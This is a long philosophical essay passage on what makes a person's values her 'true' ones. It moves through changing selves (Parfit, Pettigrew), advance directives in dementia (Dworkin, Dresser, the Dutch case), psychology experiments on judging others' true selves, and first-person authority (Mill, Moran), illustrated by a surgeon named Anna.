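It isn't enough for Anna's critics to say that family matters more than work. Someone who thinks no mother should put an operating list ahead of her children's childhood needs to know whether Anna's children are lonely or well looked after, and the five facts about Anna don't include this. If they are neglected, Foot would find fault with Anna's priorities however firmly she endorsed them. If they are thriving, with a father who is home by five, it is hard to see what standard would require her to work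 fifty hours rather than seventy. A strict enough morality might require more than seventy, since patients will die if nobody operates on them.

Kirwin's account also suggests that, if the evenings at home and the work on the ward are both valuable in themselves, each of the two imagined months could teach Anna to see a value that was already there. It wouldn't matter much that the months left her wanting different hours, because someone who goes to a concert one week and a football match the next may learn to appreciate both. But seeing clearly that two things are good doesn't tell her how much of each to choose, and a realist may well think that several answers would be equally good.

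## Earlier selves against later selves

Anna may live with her decision about the ward for twenty years, and by then she may care about different things. Most of the tests so far consider the values a person has at one time, or the values an improved version of her would have. But people's values also change in ordinary life, and a decision that fits a person's current values may look foolish to her later.

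### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking her is only his later self. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

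Normally, the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it. But a smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't release her by begging for one, because craving clouds his judgment. Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the husband's judgment, yet his wife may still feel that doing what he asks would betray the young man she married. Parfit thinks this feeling makes sense if she regards the promise as made to somebody who, in a way, no longer exists.

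This draws on Parfit's theory that a person's survival over time consists mainly in psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Overlapping chains of these connections link a man of sixty to the boy he was at ten, but the two may have few direct connections. Historians can speak of medieval England and post-imperial England as successive nations, and Parfit thought we could likewise speak of successive selves when the connections are weak. He claimed that this theory makes the wife's loyalty more plausible, but didn't claim that it proves her right.

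The theory also weakens the young man's position. Parfit found it plausible that a person can bind only his present self, much as he can't make promises on a stranger's behalf. If the middle-aged husband is too different from the young man to release the wife, he can ask what right the young man had to give away his inheritance. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit thought, and that living in his world might be far harder than he allowed.

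Most readers probably side with the young man, but perhaps only because they prefer his politics. Suppose a young reactionary leaves his estates to a society for the restoration of serfdom, makes his wife give the same promise, and then becomes a socialist at forty. Few people would want her to keep that promise.

Endorsement doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later self's values are the true ones, because each self may endorse its own. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that an endorsement test must specify when a person has to endorse a desire. If endorsing it at the time is enough, an addict may pass. If the person must have endorsed it beforehand, many parents will fail, because they didn't want a parent's priorities until they had them. Second-order desires are little help, since they often change along with the desires they are about.

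### Whether people see it coming

The young Russian expected to change, but *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues from a set of studies that people generally underestimate how much they will change.

For the study on values, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a popular television show. Participants rated how important ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security, were to them. Some then rated the same values as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers measured the size of the differences, ignoring their direction, and compared the change people expected with the change remembered by people ten years older, such as 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds. Forecasters expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap shrank with age but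 remained among people aged 50 and over.

This would show an error of forecasting only if the older people's memories were accurate. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had not followed anybody over time. For personality, the researchers made a partial check against a separate survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart. On a measure where higher numbers mean less change, actual change in that survey was 0.52, while the researchers' own participants remembered change of 0.51 and predicted change of 0.65. So people seemed to remember past change about accurately and underestimate future change, although the two groups had taken different personality tests. The researchers made no such check for values.

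The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a statistical problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single forecast is 50, halfway between 35 and 65. The researchers would record that she expected no change, even though she expected to move by 15 points. According to the same post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data where they could, and the effect largely disappeared.

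Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people directly how much they expect to change. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked students in Britain and Macau to rate their past and future change on a scale from 1 to 7. The British students said their values had changed more in the last ten years (5.10) than they would in the next ten (3.83), while the Chinese students gave almost equal ratings (4.68 and 4.67). But the British students were about 22 on average, so they were looking back to when they were about 12, and they may have been right to expect less change in the next ten years. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* similarly found that young adults' expectations about their own openness and extraversion matched the usual pattern for their age.

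The evidence about personality is newer and better. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and compared the answers with eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. The Americans ranked personality traits among the most stable characteristics, but in the surveys these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. However, the Americans were judging people in general, and personality rather than values. All this gives Anna some reason to doubt her feeling at 45 that her values are now settled, but it doesn't show how they will change, or what she should do if she knew.

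### Giving every self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. One of his examples is a modern version of the nobleman. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks that whichever self is making the decision should take all the others into account. The value of an option a is

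V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and P is the probability she now gives s if she chooses a. Each U is the utility that one of her selves assigns to s. Each α is the weight given to that self; the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. She should choose the option with the highest V.

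Pettigrew averages the utilities of all the selves but uses only the present self's probabilities. He thinks that when one member of a group decides for everyone, the others can complain if she considers only what she wants herself, but not if she relies on her best information about the facts.

Suppose that Anna must either lead the new ward or cut her hours, and that her selves at 30, 45 and 65 value the options as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

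| | Lead the ward | Cut her hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anna at 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Anna at 45 | 6 | 5 |
| Anna at 65 | 3 | 9 |

If she is certain of these figures, she only has to take two weighted averages. With equal weights, the ward comes to (10 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3 and shorter hours to (2 + 5 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3, so she should take the ward. Now suppose that the weights are 0.1 at 30, 0.5 at 45 and 0.4 at 65:

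- ward: 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.2
- shorter hours: 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.3

She should now cut her hours, although none of her selves has changed its mind. If she gave no weight to her 30-year-old self, shorter hours would be the better choice whenever her 65-year-old self had more than a seventh of the weight.

In the table, Anna has the same values at 65 whatever she does. But twenty years in charge might make her proud of the ward, so that at 65 she would give it 8 rather than 3. With the second set of weights, the ward would then score 7.2, well ahead of shorter hours. If she thought this change had an even chance of happening, the ward would score 6.2, just behind shorter hours. So choosing the ward can help to give Anna the later values that count in favour of choosing it. Pettigrew describes a disturbing version of this, in which a government uses subliminal messages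 and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad the government did it, rather as Beth may be grateful to the dean.

Pettigrew acknowledges two other difficulties with the method. It needs a common scale for the different selves' utilities, and some philosophers doubt that one exists. A 10 from an excitable young surgeon may not mean the same as a 10 from a calm retired one. The verdict can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. But if he separates the outcomes in which she is an introvert from those in which she is an extrovert, and his later selves come to prefer whichever they expect her to be, adopting scores 0. He answers that one level of description is the right one.

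### What could fix the weights

The simplest rule gives all the weight to the present self. Anna would then take the ward, since at 45 she slightly prefers it. But the rule would also let a 25-year-old who cares nothing about old age spend everything she has, and her older self, who would have to live on nothing, would have no say.

Giving every year of life equal weight gives the past too much weight. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It would be odd for her to join the band because she once wanted to be a musician. Still, past selves may have some claim on us. If Anna at 30 gave up her evenings to train for a post like this one, Anna at 45 may owe her something, as we may owe something to parents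 who made sacrifices for us.

Parfit's theory suggests that a self should have less weight the more weakly it is connected to the present one. This fits how people care about their futures, but the weights shift as time passes. At 45, Anna might care little about herself at 65 and sign a contract that runs until then. At 60, she would care much more and might pay a lot to get out of it.

We could also give more weight to the selves with better values, but that requires an external standard. If Anna asks her selves which weights to use, they may disagree about that too, and she would need weights to combine their answers. A rule for dividing influence between her selves can be fair without showing which of them holds her true values, and the resulting average may not match her values at any age.

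### Values that people partly make

Pettigrew's method requires some idea of what one's later selves will value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that for some major choices nobody can have this idea in advance. Some experiences teach a person things she could not have learned any other way, and some also change what she cares about most. Having a child usually does both. A childless woman can't know what it will be like for her to love her child, so she can't work out the value of having a child by imagining it.

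Paul suggested that a woman deciding whether to have a child could choose by asking whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like. Pettigrew replies that her ignorance is a kind of uncertainty, so she can assign a probability to each way she might come to feel. Curiosity also seems a weak reason on its own, since the addiction specialist who made herself an addict was curious too. On Paul's view, a value can be true of a person at a time, in the sense that she really holds it then. But a mother's devotion need not have been hidden in her before the birth, and staying childless would not have kept her from her true self.

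Agnes Callard thinks this leaves out the effort people put into acquiring values. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a class in classical music to learn to appreciate it. The student doesn't yet love the music, so that love can't be her reason. She may promise herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony, but if chocolate or a good grade were all she wanted, she wouldn't mind that the music didn't move her. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that looks ahead to a value she only partly grasps. When she listens again to a piece that bored her, she is trying to get something right, and only her later self will be able to say properly what she was seeking.

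This describes how most people become musicians, doctors or even parents better than Paul's account does, since they usually practise caring before they care fully. It also lets us apply the term "true value" to a value that is still forming. The student doesn't yet fully love music, but she isn't pretending to, and we can judge her progress by what she notices and whether she still needs the chocolate. But a recruit who is learning to admire a gang's brutality might describe his progress in the same way. We can call her change learning and his corruption only if we assume that the music has something worth appreciating and the brutality does not.

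Jean-Paul Sartre gave choice a larger role. In a 1945 lecture, he described a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940, by joining the Free French in England. But his mother lived only for him and would despair if he left. Sartre thought that no moral doctrine could decide between going and staying. The student couldn't rely on the strength of his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. And when he chose Sartre as his adviser, he already had a fair idea of the advice he would get. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

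If Sartre is right, the student has no true ranking of his mother and the war until he commits himself to one by acting. Carlsmith's view that people partly create their values is similar. Charles Taylor objected that the student is torn only because both claims already bind him. He can't escape by deciding that his mother's despair doesn't matter, as he could if values were up to him. On Taylor's view, the student can decide what comes first, but not what matters at all. The same may be true of Anna and her hours.

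### Margo

The student and the music lover can look back and say whether they were right. Dementia can remove that ability while leaving the person with strong likes and dislikes.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom a medical student had visited and called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she kept painting much the same picture. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

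Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as enjoying a sandwich or a familiar tune. Critical interests are interests in living the kind of life one thinks good, for instance by raising children well or keeping one's independence. He thought Margo could no longer form critical interests but still had those she had formed earlier, because her illness is part of the same life. A man can have a critical interest in his children's success even if he never learns how they fared. Dworkin understood autonomy as protecting people's ability to shape their lives by their own convictions, and Margo exercised that ability when she signed. He concluded that both her autonomy and her good, taken over her whole life, favour withholding the antibiotics, though he admitted that other reasons might make people unwilling to do so.

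Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer and bioethicist, replied in 1995 that this gives the document too much authority. Many people live day to day, with no view of how their lives should go as a whole. Those who sign such documents often know little about living with dementia and may expect it to be worse than it is. A competent patient can change her mind when she learns more about her illness, but Margo no longer can. Dresser also used Parfit's theory to argue that if Margo has few psychological connections with the woman who signed, it is unclear why Margo should die because of that woman's wishes. Dresser thought carers should attend to the patient as she is now, and Margo enjoys her days.

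Taken literally, the appeal to Parfit proves too much, since it implies that Margo's daughter is visiting a stranger, which the daughter doesn't believe. Dresser's other points don't depend on it, but they don't refute Dworkin in the case of a nurse who has cared for people with dementia for thirty years, has firm views about how her life should end, and signs the same document. Her conflict is between what she valued for most of her life and what she enjoys now.

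### Valuing without much memory

Dworkin and Dresser both say little about patients who still value things. In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things long after they have lost a sense of their lives as a whole. On her account, a person who values something, rather than merely desiring it, believes it would be a mistake to stop valuing it, and often ties her self-respect to living up to that value. Neither requires her to remember last week. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a patient at a day centre who took a keen interest in a psychologist's research project because he saw it as real scientific work. He dismissed the centre's games as "filler".

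If Jaworska is right, Dr B's present values have a claim to respect that his present pleasures alone would not justify. He may need other people to help him work out how to act on those values, but that doesn't cancel his authority over which ends to pursue. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) distinguishes four parts of valuing: having values, having access to them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. Someone like Dr B might keep the first two and struggle with the others. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) describes a later stage, at which a patient still shows pleasure or aversion but can't relate it to any idea of what is valuable to him.

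Margo could be at either stage, and her contentment alone doesn't tell us which. Dworkin's description of her may be accurate if she paints because she likes the colours. But if she would be ashamed to leave a picture unfinished, she still has a value, and it gives her something to live for.

### The Dutch case

The Dutch euthanasia law of 2002 allows a written request to replace a spoken one when a patient can no longer express her will. In 2016, a doctor in a nursing home in The Hague relied on this provision to end the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. The woman had written that she didn't want to live in a home for people with dementia, but also that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In the home she was often distressed. She sometimes said she wanted to die, and at other times that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her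 coffee without telling her. When the woman sat up during the final injections, her family held her while the doctor finished.

In the first such prosecution under the law, a court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. The Supreme Court let that outcome stand in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the law's other conditions are met, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may also consider what the patient intended when interpreting the request, not only its literal wording.

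The committees that review euthanasia cases changed their guidance that November. A doctor no longer has to agree the time or manner of death with a patient who can't understand the conversation, and may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to become agitated. Doctors may still refuse, and few agree to perform euthanasia in these cases. The committees reported fewer than ten such deaths in each of 2022 and 2023, out of roughly 9,000 euthanasia cases a year.

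The ruling is closer to Dworkin's view than to Dresser's, because it lets the earlier request stand in for a present one. But since the patient must also be suffering now, it would not allow a doctor to end the life of someone as cheerful as Margo, whatever she had signed. The harder question in The Hague was what the woman meant when she said it was too soon. If she could still value staying alive, Jaworska's argument suggests that the remark should have counted against the document. Dworkin would give the remark little weight if it only expressed a passing mood. The document left the timing to her judgment, which she had since lost, so her doctor had to rely on relatives and colleagues. Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose.

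A person who writes an advance directive today can say whether her later contentment or refusal should override it. That would spare her doctor some guesswork, but Dresser could point out that the instruction still comes from the earlier self.

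## How observers pick out someone's true self

The doctor in The Hague relied on relatives and colleagues, who had to judge which of the woman's conflicting remarks showed what she really wanted. People often make such judgments about one another, mostly without using a philosopher's test. Psychologists have studied these judgments, usually by describing someone who has changed or is in conflict and asking participants which side is the person's true self. The answers depend considerably on what the participants themselves think is good.

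### Changes for the better

In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 people read about twelve characters who had each changed in some way. Omar, for instance, used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Four characters had changed for the better, four for the worse and four in a morally neutral way, such as switching to a different kind of computer. Other participants read about the same changes in reverse, so that Omar went from respecting minorities to mistreating them. Participants said whether each change came from the character's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self (things he had learned from society or other people), or neither. They chose the true self more often for changes for the better than for changes for the worse.

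The second study, with 201 people, described characters who changed in ways that liberals or conservatives tend to favour, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from atheist to religious. Each group was more inclined to see the character's true self emerging when the change matched its own politics, though the effect was small.

The third study in Newman, De Freitas and Knobe's *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014) described a man whose feelings and beliefs about homosexuality conflict. In one version, he strongly desires to sleep with other men but has concluded on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. In the other, he accepts homosexuality on reflection but feels disgusted by it. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of his true self but not the condemning one, and conservatives tended to do the opposite. So neither group consistently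 identified the true self with reflection or with feeling.

In a 2009 experiment, Knobe and Roedder asked participants whether a man named Jim valued something he felt pulled towards. Some participants read about a Jim who lives in a culture where most people believe in racial equality. He agrees with them, but he sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it, and he wishes the pull would stop. Other participants read about a Jim who agrees with his racist culture but feels an unwelcome pull towards equality. By Frankfurt's test and Watson's, neither Jim values what he feels pulled towards. But participants tended to say that the first Jim didn't value discrimination and that the second did value equality.

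The second Jim is much like Huckleberry Finn, so the result supports the suspicion that readers treat Huck's sympathy as truly his because they approve of it. The experiment also makes another explanation of the first study less likely. Participants in that study might have thought that people learn racism from society but don't need to learn kindness, in which case "surface self" would have been a sensible answer for the bad changes whatever they approved of. But each Jim shares the beliefs of the people around him and feels a pull against them, so society could equally well have taught either of them his beliefs.

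Some participants in the third study did not choose a side. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that liberals counted the first man's desire as part of his true self and conservatives did not, but that many participants thought the second man's true self included both his disgust and his principles. These participants seem to have regarded him as fundamentally divided, a possibility that Watson also allowed.

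### A larger test

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans recruited online. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Lee and Feldman left out the third study, partly because it touched on religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States.

Both results replicated. Participants chose the true self for an average of 2.72 of the four changes for the better, 2.14 of the four for the worse and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. The type of change explained less of the variation in their answers than in the original study. Its partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains after setting the others aside) was 0.20 rather than 0.39. Such drops are common when researchers repeat a small study with many more people. But this figure also reflects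 the neutral changes, and the gap between good and bad changes alone was no smaller than before, at 0.62 standard deviations compared with 0.53.

The political effect was much larger than in the original, with a partial eta squared of 0.35 rather than 0.04. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.11 on average and changes in a conservative direction 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. Lee and Feldman had let people call themselves independent, so the liberals and conservatives they compared may have been more committed.

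The detailed results don't fit the simple idea that people blame bad behaviour on the surface self. In four of the eight moral scenarios, more participants attributed the change for the worse to the true self than to the surface self. When participants rated the two selves separately from 0 to 100, the surface-self ratings were almost identical for good and bad changes (47.4 and 47.6). Results also varied a lot between scenarios. In one about alcoholism, 65 per cent of participants attributed the change for the better to the true self, and 35 per cent attributed the change for the worse to it. In one about a boss, the pattern was reversed, with 44 per cent for the better and 59 per cent for the worse.

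Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted social norms, to check whether people regard conventional behaviour as authentic. The correlation between fitting the norms and reflecting the true self was weak, at 0.15 for changes for the better, 0.09 for changes for the worse, 0.21 for liberal changes and 0.16 for conservative ones. The correlation was close to zero when participants had to choose between the two selves. Even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation, so respect for convention is at most a small part of the explanation.

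### Who seems to be the same person

In 2014, Strohminger and Nichols asked people to imagine that someone's traits had changed. According to Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), people thought a person would change most if her moral traits, such as empathy, changed, and less if she became more or less shy. Strohminger and colleagues report that memory also mattered less than moral traits. Later research found that even Buddhist Tibetans, who explicitly deny that there is a self, considered moral traits the most central to who someone is.

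Strohminger and Nichols also studied the families of real patients. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages moral capacities, whereas Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis movement. Relatives thought the patients with frontotemporal dementia had changed most in who they were deep down. Even when a disease mainly affected other parts of the mind, relatives' view of whether the patient was still essentially the same person depended almost entirely on whether her moral capacities had survived.

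This may be why Margo's daughter doesn't think she is visiting a stranger. Margo has lost many memories, but if she is as kind as ever, her daughter will probably see the same woman. However, the daughter may be judging whether she and her mother can still have their old relationship, which is different from whether her mother's values have survived. If Margo still prized her independence but had become spiteful, she might seem like a stranger even though she had kept many of her old values.

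### Misanthropes and three other countries

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, tested whether the belief that people are good deep down is peculiar to optimists or to Americans. They first showed 280 Americans six of the changes from the 2014 study and measured their misanthropy, or lack of faith in other people. Some participants predicted whether each character would go back to his old ways, and others rated how true he was now being to himself. The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected reformed characters to relapse, but misanthropy made no difference to their judgments about the true self. Even the most misanthropic participants, about forty people, rated characters who changed for the better as truer to themselves (an average of 5.92 out of 9) than those who changed for the worse (4.10).

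De Freitas and colleagues then used the full 2014 design with 712 people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. They dropped 161 who failed an attention check, including 68 of the 170 Singaporeans. In every country, people credited the true self with more good changes than bad ones, and the gap didn't differ significantly between countries. But Americans credited it with the most good changes, an average of 2.51 out of four, compared with 2.15 in Russia, 1.77 in Singapore and 1.68 in Colombia. The participants outside the United States came from universities, so older or less educated people there might answer differently.

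Commentators in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* suggested that people see the true self as good because they are protecting their own reputations or overrating their own virtue. That may play some part, since Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 82.8 out of 100 for goodness and the average person's 71.8. But it doesn't explain why people also think well of strangers' true selves. De Freitas and colleagues prefer the more general explanation that people tend to assume things have hidden essences and that these essences are good. In another study, participants who read about a nation with both good and bad laws tended to think that the good laws reflected what the nation really was.

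### Whether the true self is a fiction

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They give two reasons:

- What observers attribute to the true self depends on their own values. Someone who thinks same-sex desire is wrong will say that the wish to resist it is the real person, and people with high scores for psychopathy give moral traits less weight.
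- Evidence makes little difference. People will say that a thoroughly dishonest man is good deep down when nothing he does suggests it. Researchers had managed to stop participants assuming a good true self only by telling them outright that a character had a bad one.

The first reason justifies trusting observers less, but it doesn't show that there is no fact for them to get right or wrong. Football supporters see more fouls by the other team than by their own, but there is still a fact about whether the defender touched the ball. Likewise, Cohen did not conclude that his beliefs were false when he realised how much Oxford had shaped them. A liberal and a conservative may both use their own values to decide which part of the conflicted man is real, but he may still have a settled policy about how to live that neither of them has asked about.

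The second reason counts against some ideas of a true self more than others. If someone says that a cruel man is good deep down and would accept nothing as evidence to the contrary, we have no reason to believe her. But Frankfurt's test relies on evidence we can gather, such as which desire the unwilling addict says he wants to win and whether he throws away his supply. Misanthropes can also expect a reformed man to relapse and still credit the reform to his true self without ignoring evidence. The unwilling addict always relapses, and Frankfurt still counts the desire to stay clean as his own.

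So the argument counts against the idea that everyone has a hidden, reliably good core. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman don't need that idea, and their tests don't have to match what people ordinarily mean by a true self. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses a case where the two differ, in which a man called Pierpont disapproves of his own homosexual desires, as his church taught him to. According to Knobe, members of the public most often say that the desires are the real Pierpont, whereas most philosophers have sided with a person's considered commitments. A philosopher can say that the public is mistaken.

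This reply creates a problem for philosophers, because they have supported their tests partly by appealing to readers' reactions to cases. Most readers agree with Frankfurt that the desire to stay clean is more truly the addict's own, but most also think he would be better off clean, and that approval may explain their agreement. Checking this requires a case in which someone disowns a desire that we admire. The second Jim is such a case, and people tended to see the desire he disowned as more truly his own. If approval explains both reactions, readers' agreement about the addict gives Frankfurt little support. He could keep his test and disregard both reactions, but he would then need another reason for us to accept it. Bratman has such a reason for his own test, because policies organize a person's life whether or not anyone else approves of them.

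### Two observers of Anna

Participants in these experiments read a few lines about a stranger, while Anna's husband and sister have known her for years. Knowing her well might reduce the bias, or it might only give a biased observer more facts to choose from. Until someone tests this, anyone who sorts another person's values into true and apparent, including a doctor assessing a patient, should expect their judgement to lean towards their own values. Asking the person being judged helps, although people can also be wrong about their own attitudes.

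Suppose that Anna's sister thinks nothing matters more than family, and that her colleague regards surgery as a calling. We can predict roughly how each would interpret the five facts:

| Fact about Anna | Her sister | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| She works seventy hours and turns down leave | a habit she can't break | what she really cares about |
| She says her children matter more | her real priorities | what people expect a mother to say |
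| She wishes the pull of work were weaker | what she wants deep down | tiredness, or guilt |
| Her parents praised only achievement | the source of a drive that isn't hers | the start of a drive she has long since made her own |
| The two months would leave her wanting different hours | she thinks clearly in the quiet month | she finds out what she can do on the ward |

If Anna cut her hours, her sister would probably say that she had finally become herself, and her colleague that she had given in to pressure. If she took the ward, each would probably give the other's explanation. Neither would have to invent or omit any facts. These predictions are less certain than one about racism or terrorism, because both observers may value both surgery and looking after children. They might then agree that Anna is divided, as many participants did about the man whose principles conflicted with his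 disgust.

Anna's sister could check her verdict by imagining a man whose parents praised only devotion to family. He is home by five every day, turns down every chance to do the research he says he loves, and wishes he felt less guilty about leaving the house. If she would say he is still trying to please his parents, she is judging Anna's drive by its origin. If she would call him a good father who knows what matters, her opinion of Anna probably depends more on what she thinks of families than on how Anna's parents raised her.

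## Who has authority over a person's values

Suppose that Anna's sister checks herself for bias in this way and is right that Anna values her children more than her work, despite what Anna's timetable suggests. Few people would think this entitles her sister to ring the hospital and resign on Anna's behalf, but their reasons might differ. Some would say that Anna still knows her own mind best. Others would say that what she values is up to her, or that the job is hers to keep or leave regardless of what she values.

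Each reason relies on a different kind of authority. Someone can have authority over what Anna values by being the best judge of it, by being able to settle it with a decision or declaration, or by having the right to decide what to do about it. A healthy adult usually has much of all three kinds over her own life, so people can easily argue from one to another without noticing.

But someone can have one of these kinds of authority without the others. The dean who had Beth brainwashed knew afterwards what she valued, and knew better than she did how she had come to value it, but he had no right to run her life. A prisoner can decide that his family matters more to him than his old gang, even though he has no right to go home. An eighteen-year-old has the right to choose his degree even if he has no idea what he cares about and can't make himself care about chemistry by deciding to.

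### Whether people know best what they value

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When the public interferes in something that concerns only her, it has to rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit her case, so it will probably interfere in the wrong way and in the wrong place. Mill accepted that people can be wrong about themselves, and he thought friends should reason and even plead with someone who is making a mistake. But he argued that allowing others to force her to do what they think is good for her would cause more harm than her mistakes do.

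In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people can be wrong about moral opinions they have just expressed. They asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated twelve general moral principles from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), and the rest rated twelve issues then in the Swedish news. The researchers then asked each participant to turn back to the first page, read three answers aloud and explain them.

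Two of those three statements were now the reverse of the ones she had rated. The originals were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when she turned the page, exposing the reversed versions underneath. If she had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden, her mark would now be next to a statement that it should be permitted.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of them missed at least one. When people did notice, they usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Three raters judged transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing the original answers. By the raters' unanimous judgement, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were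 no better at noticing. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9.

So a sincere statement, backed by fluent reasons, is weaker evidence of what someone values than we might expect. But Mill was mainly concerned with people's own feelings and circumstances, whereas the survey covered surveillance, prostitution and the conflict between Israel and Hamas, not personal commitments such as a mother's to her children. Politically active participants were more likely to notice the reversals at once when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles. Perhaps people know their opinions better on matters they deal with regularly, as Anna deals with hers.

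Mill's claim is also comparative. To refute it, we would have to show that other people know better, but experiments on the true self suggest that observers tend to read their own values into the people they judge. The claim is most plausible when the others are officials who have never met Anna, and less so when the other person is a husband who remembers what she said last year and the year before. If he does know better, this argument gives him no reason to hold back. Mill had another reason, which doesn't depend on who knows more. He thought a sensible person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

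### Making up one's mind

It is odd to treat Anna as merely the best-informed expert on herself, because she doesn't examine her own behaviour to find out whether she believes it will rain. She looks at the sky, just as she would if someone asked her whether it will rain. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran asks why a person should know her own mind any differently from the way others know it. His answer, developed in the 2001 book that the précis summarizes, is that she often answers a question about her own attitudes by making up her mind. When Anna's husband asks whether she wants to run the ward, she thinks about the ward, and her answer settles what she wants.

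Moran calls a statement of this kind an avowal. He contrasts it with an attribution, in which a person reports her own attitude based on evidence, as an observer might. Someone in therapy may conclude from her behavior that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. Her conclusion may be correct, but when she thinks about the parent's death, she can find nothing to be angry about, so she can report the anger but not avow it.

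If Moran is right, Anna has an authority that her husband could never acquire by watching her, however closely, because he can only predict that she will choose the ward, and the choice is hers to make. Moran borrows Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and then finds himself near a gaming table. The gambler could treat his resolution as evidence about himself, and given his record, it would be poor evidence. But whether he keeps it is up to him, and if he only tries to predict what he will do, he avoids deciding.

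But this kind of authority covers only attitudes that depend on the person's reasons. Anna can't make herself hungry by concluding that it is time for lunch, and she may not be able to weaken the pull of work by concluding that it is too strong. As Barak's case showed, deciding to value something also doesn't guarantee the feelings and habits that go with valuing it.

Conduct can also count against what a person says she values. If Anna announces on Sunday that her children come first and stays late at work on Tuesday, she may have been weak or had an emergency. If she has announced it every Sunday for three years and never changed a shift, her husband can reasonably doubt that she ever decided to put them first. There is no set number of lapses after which this doubt becomes reasonable, but before that point she is entitled to some trust. A new decision always conflicts with past conduct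 at first, so people who judged her only by that conduct would never believe that she had changed her mind.

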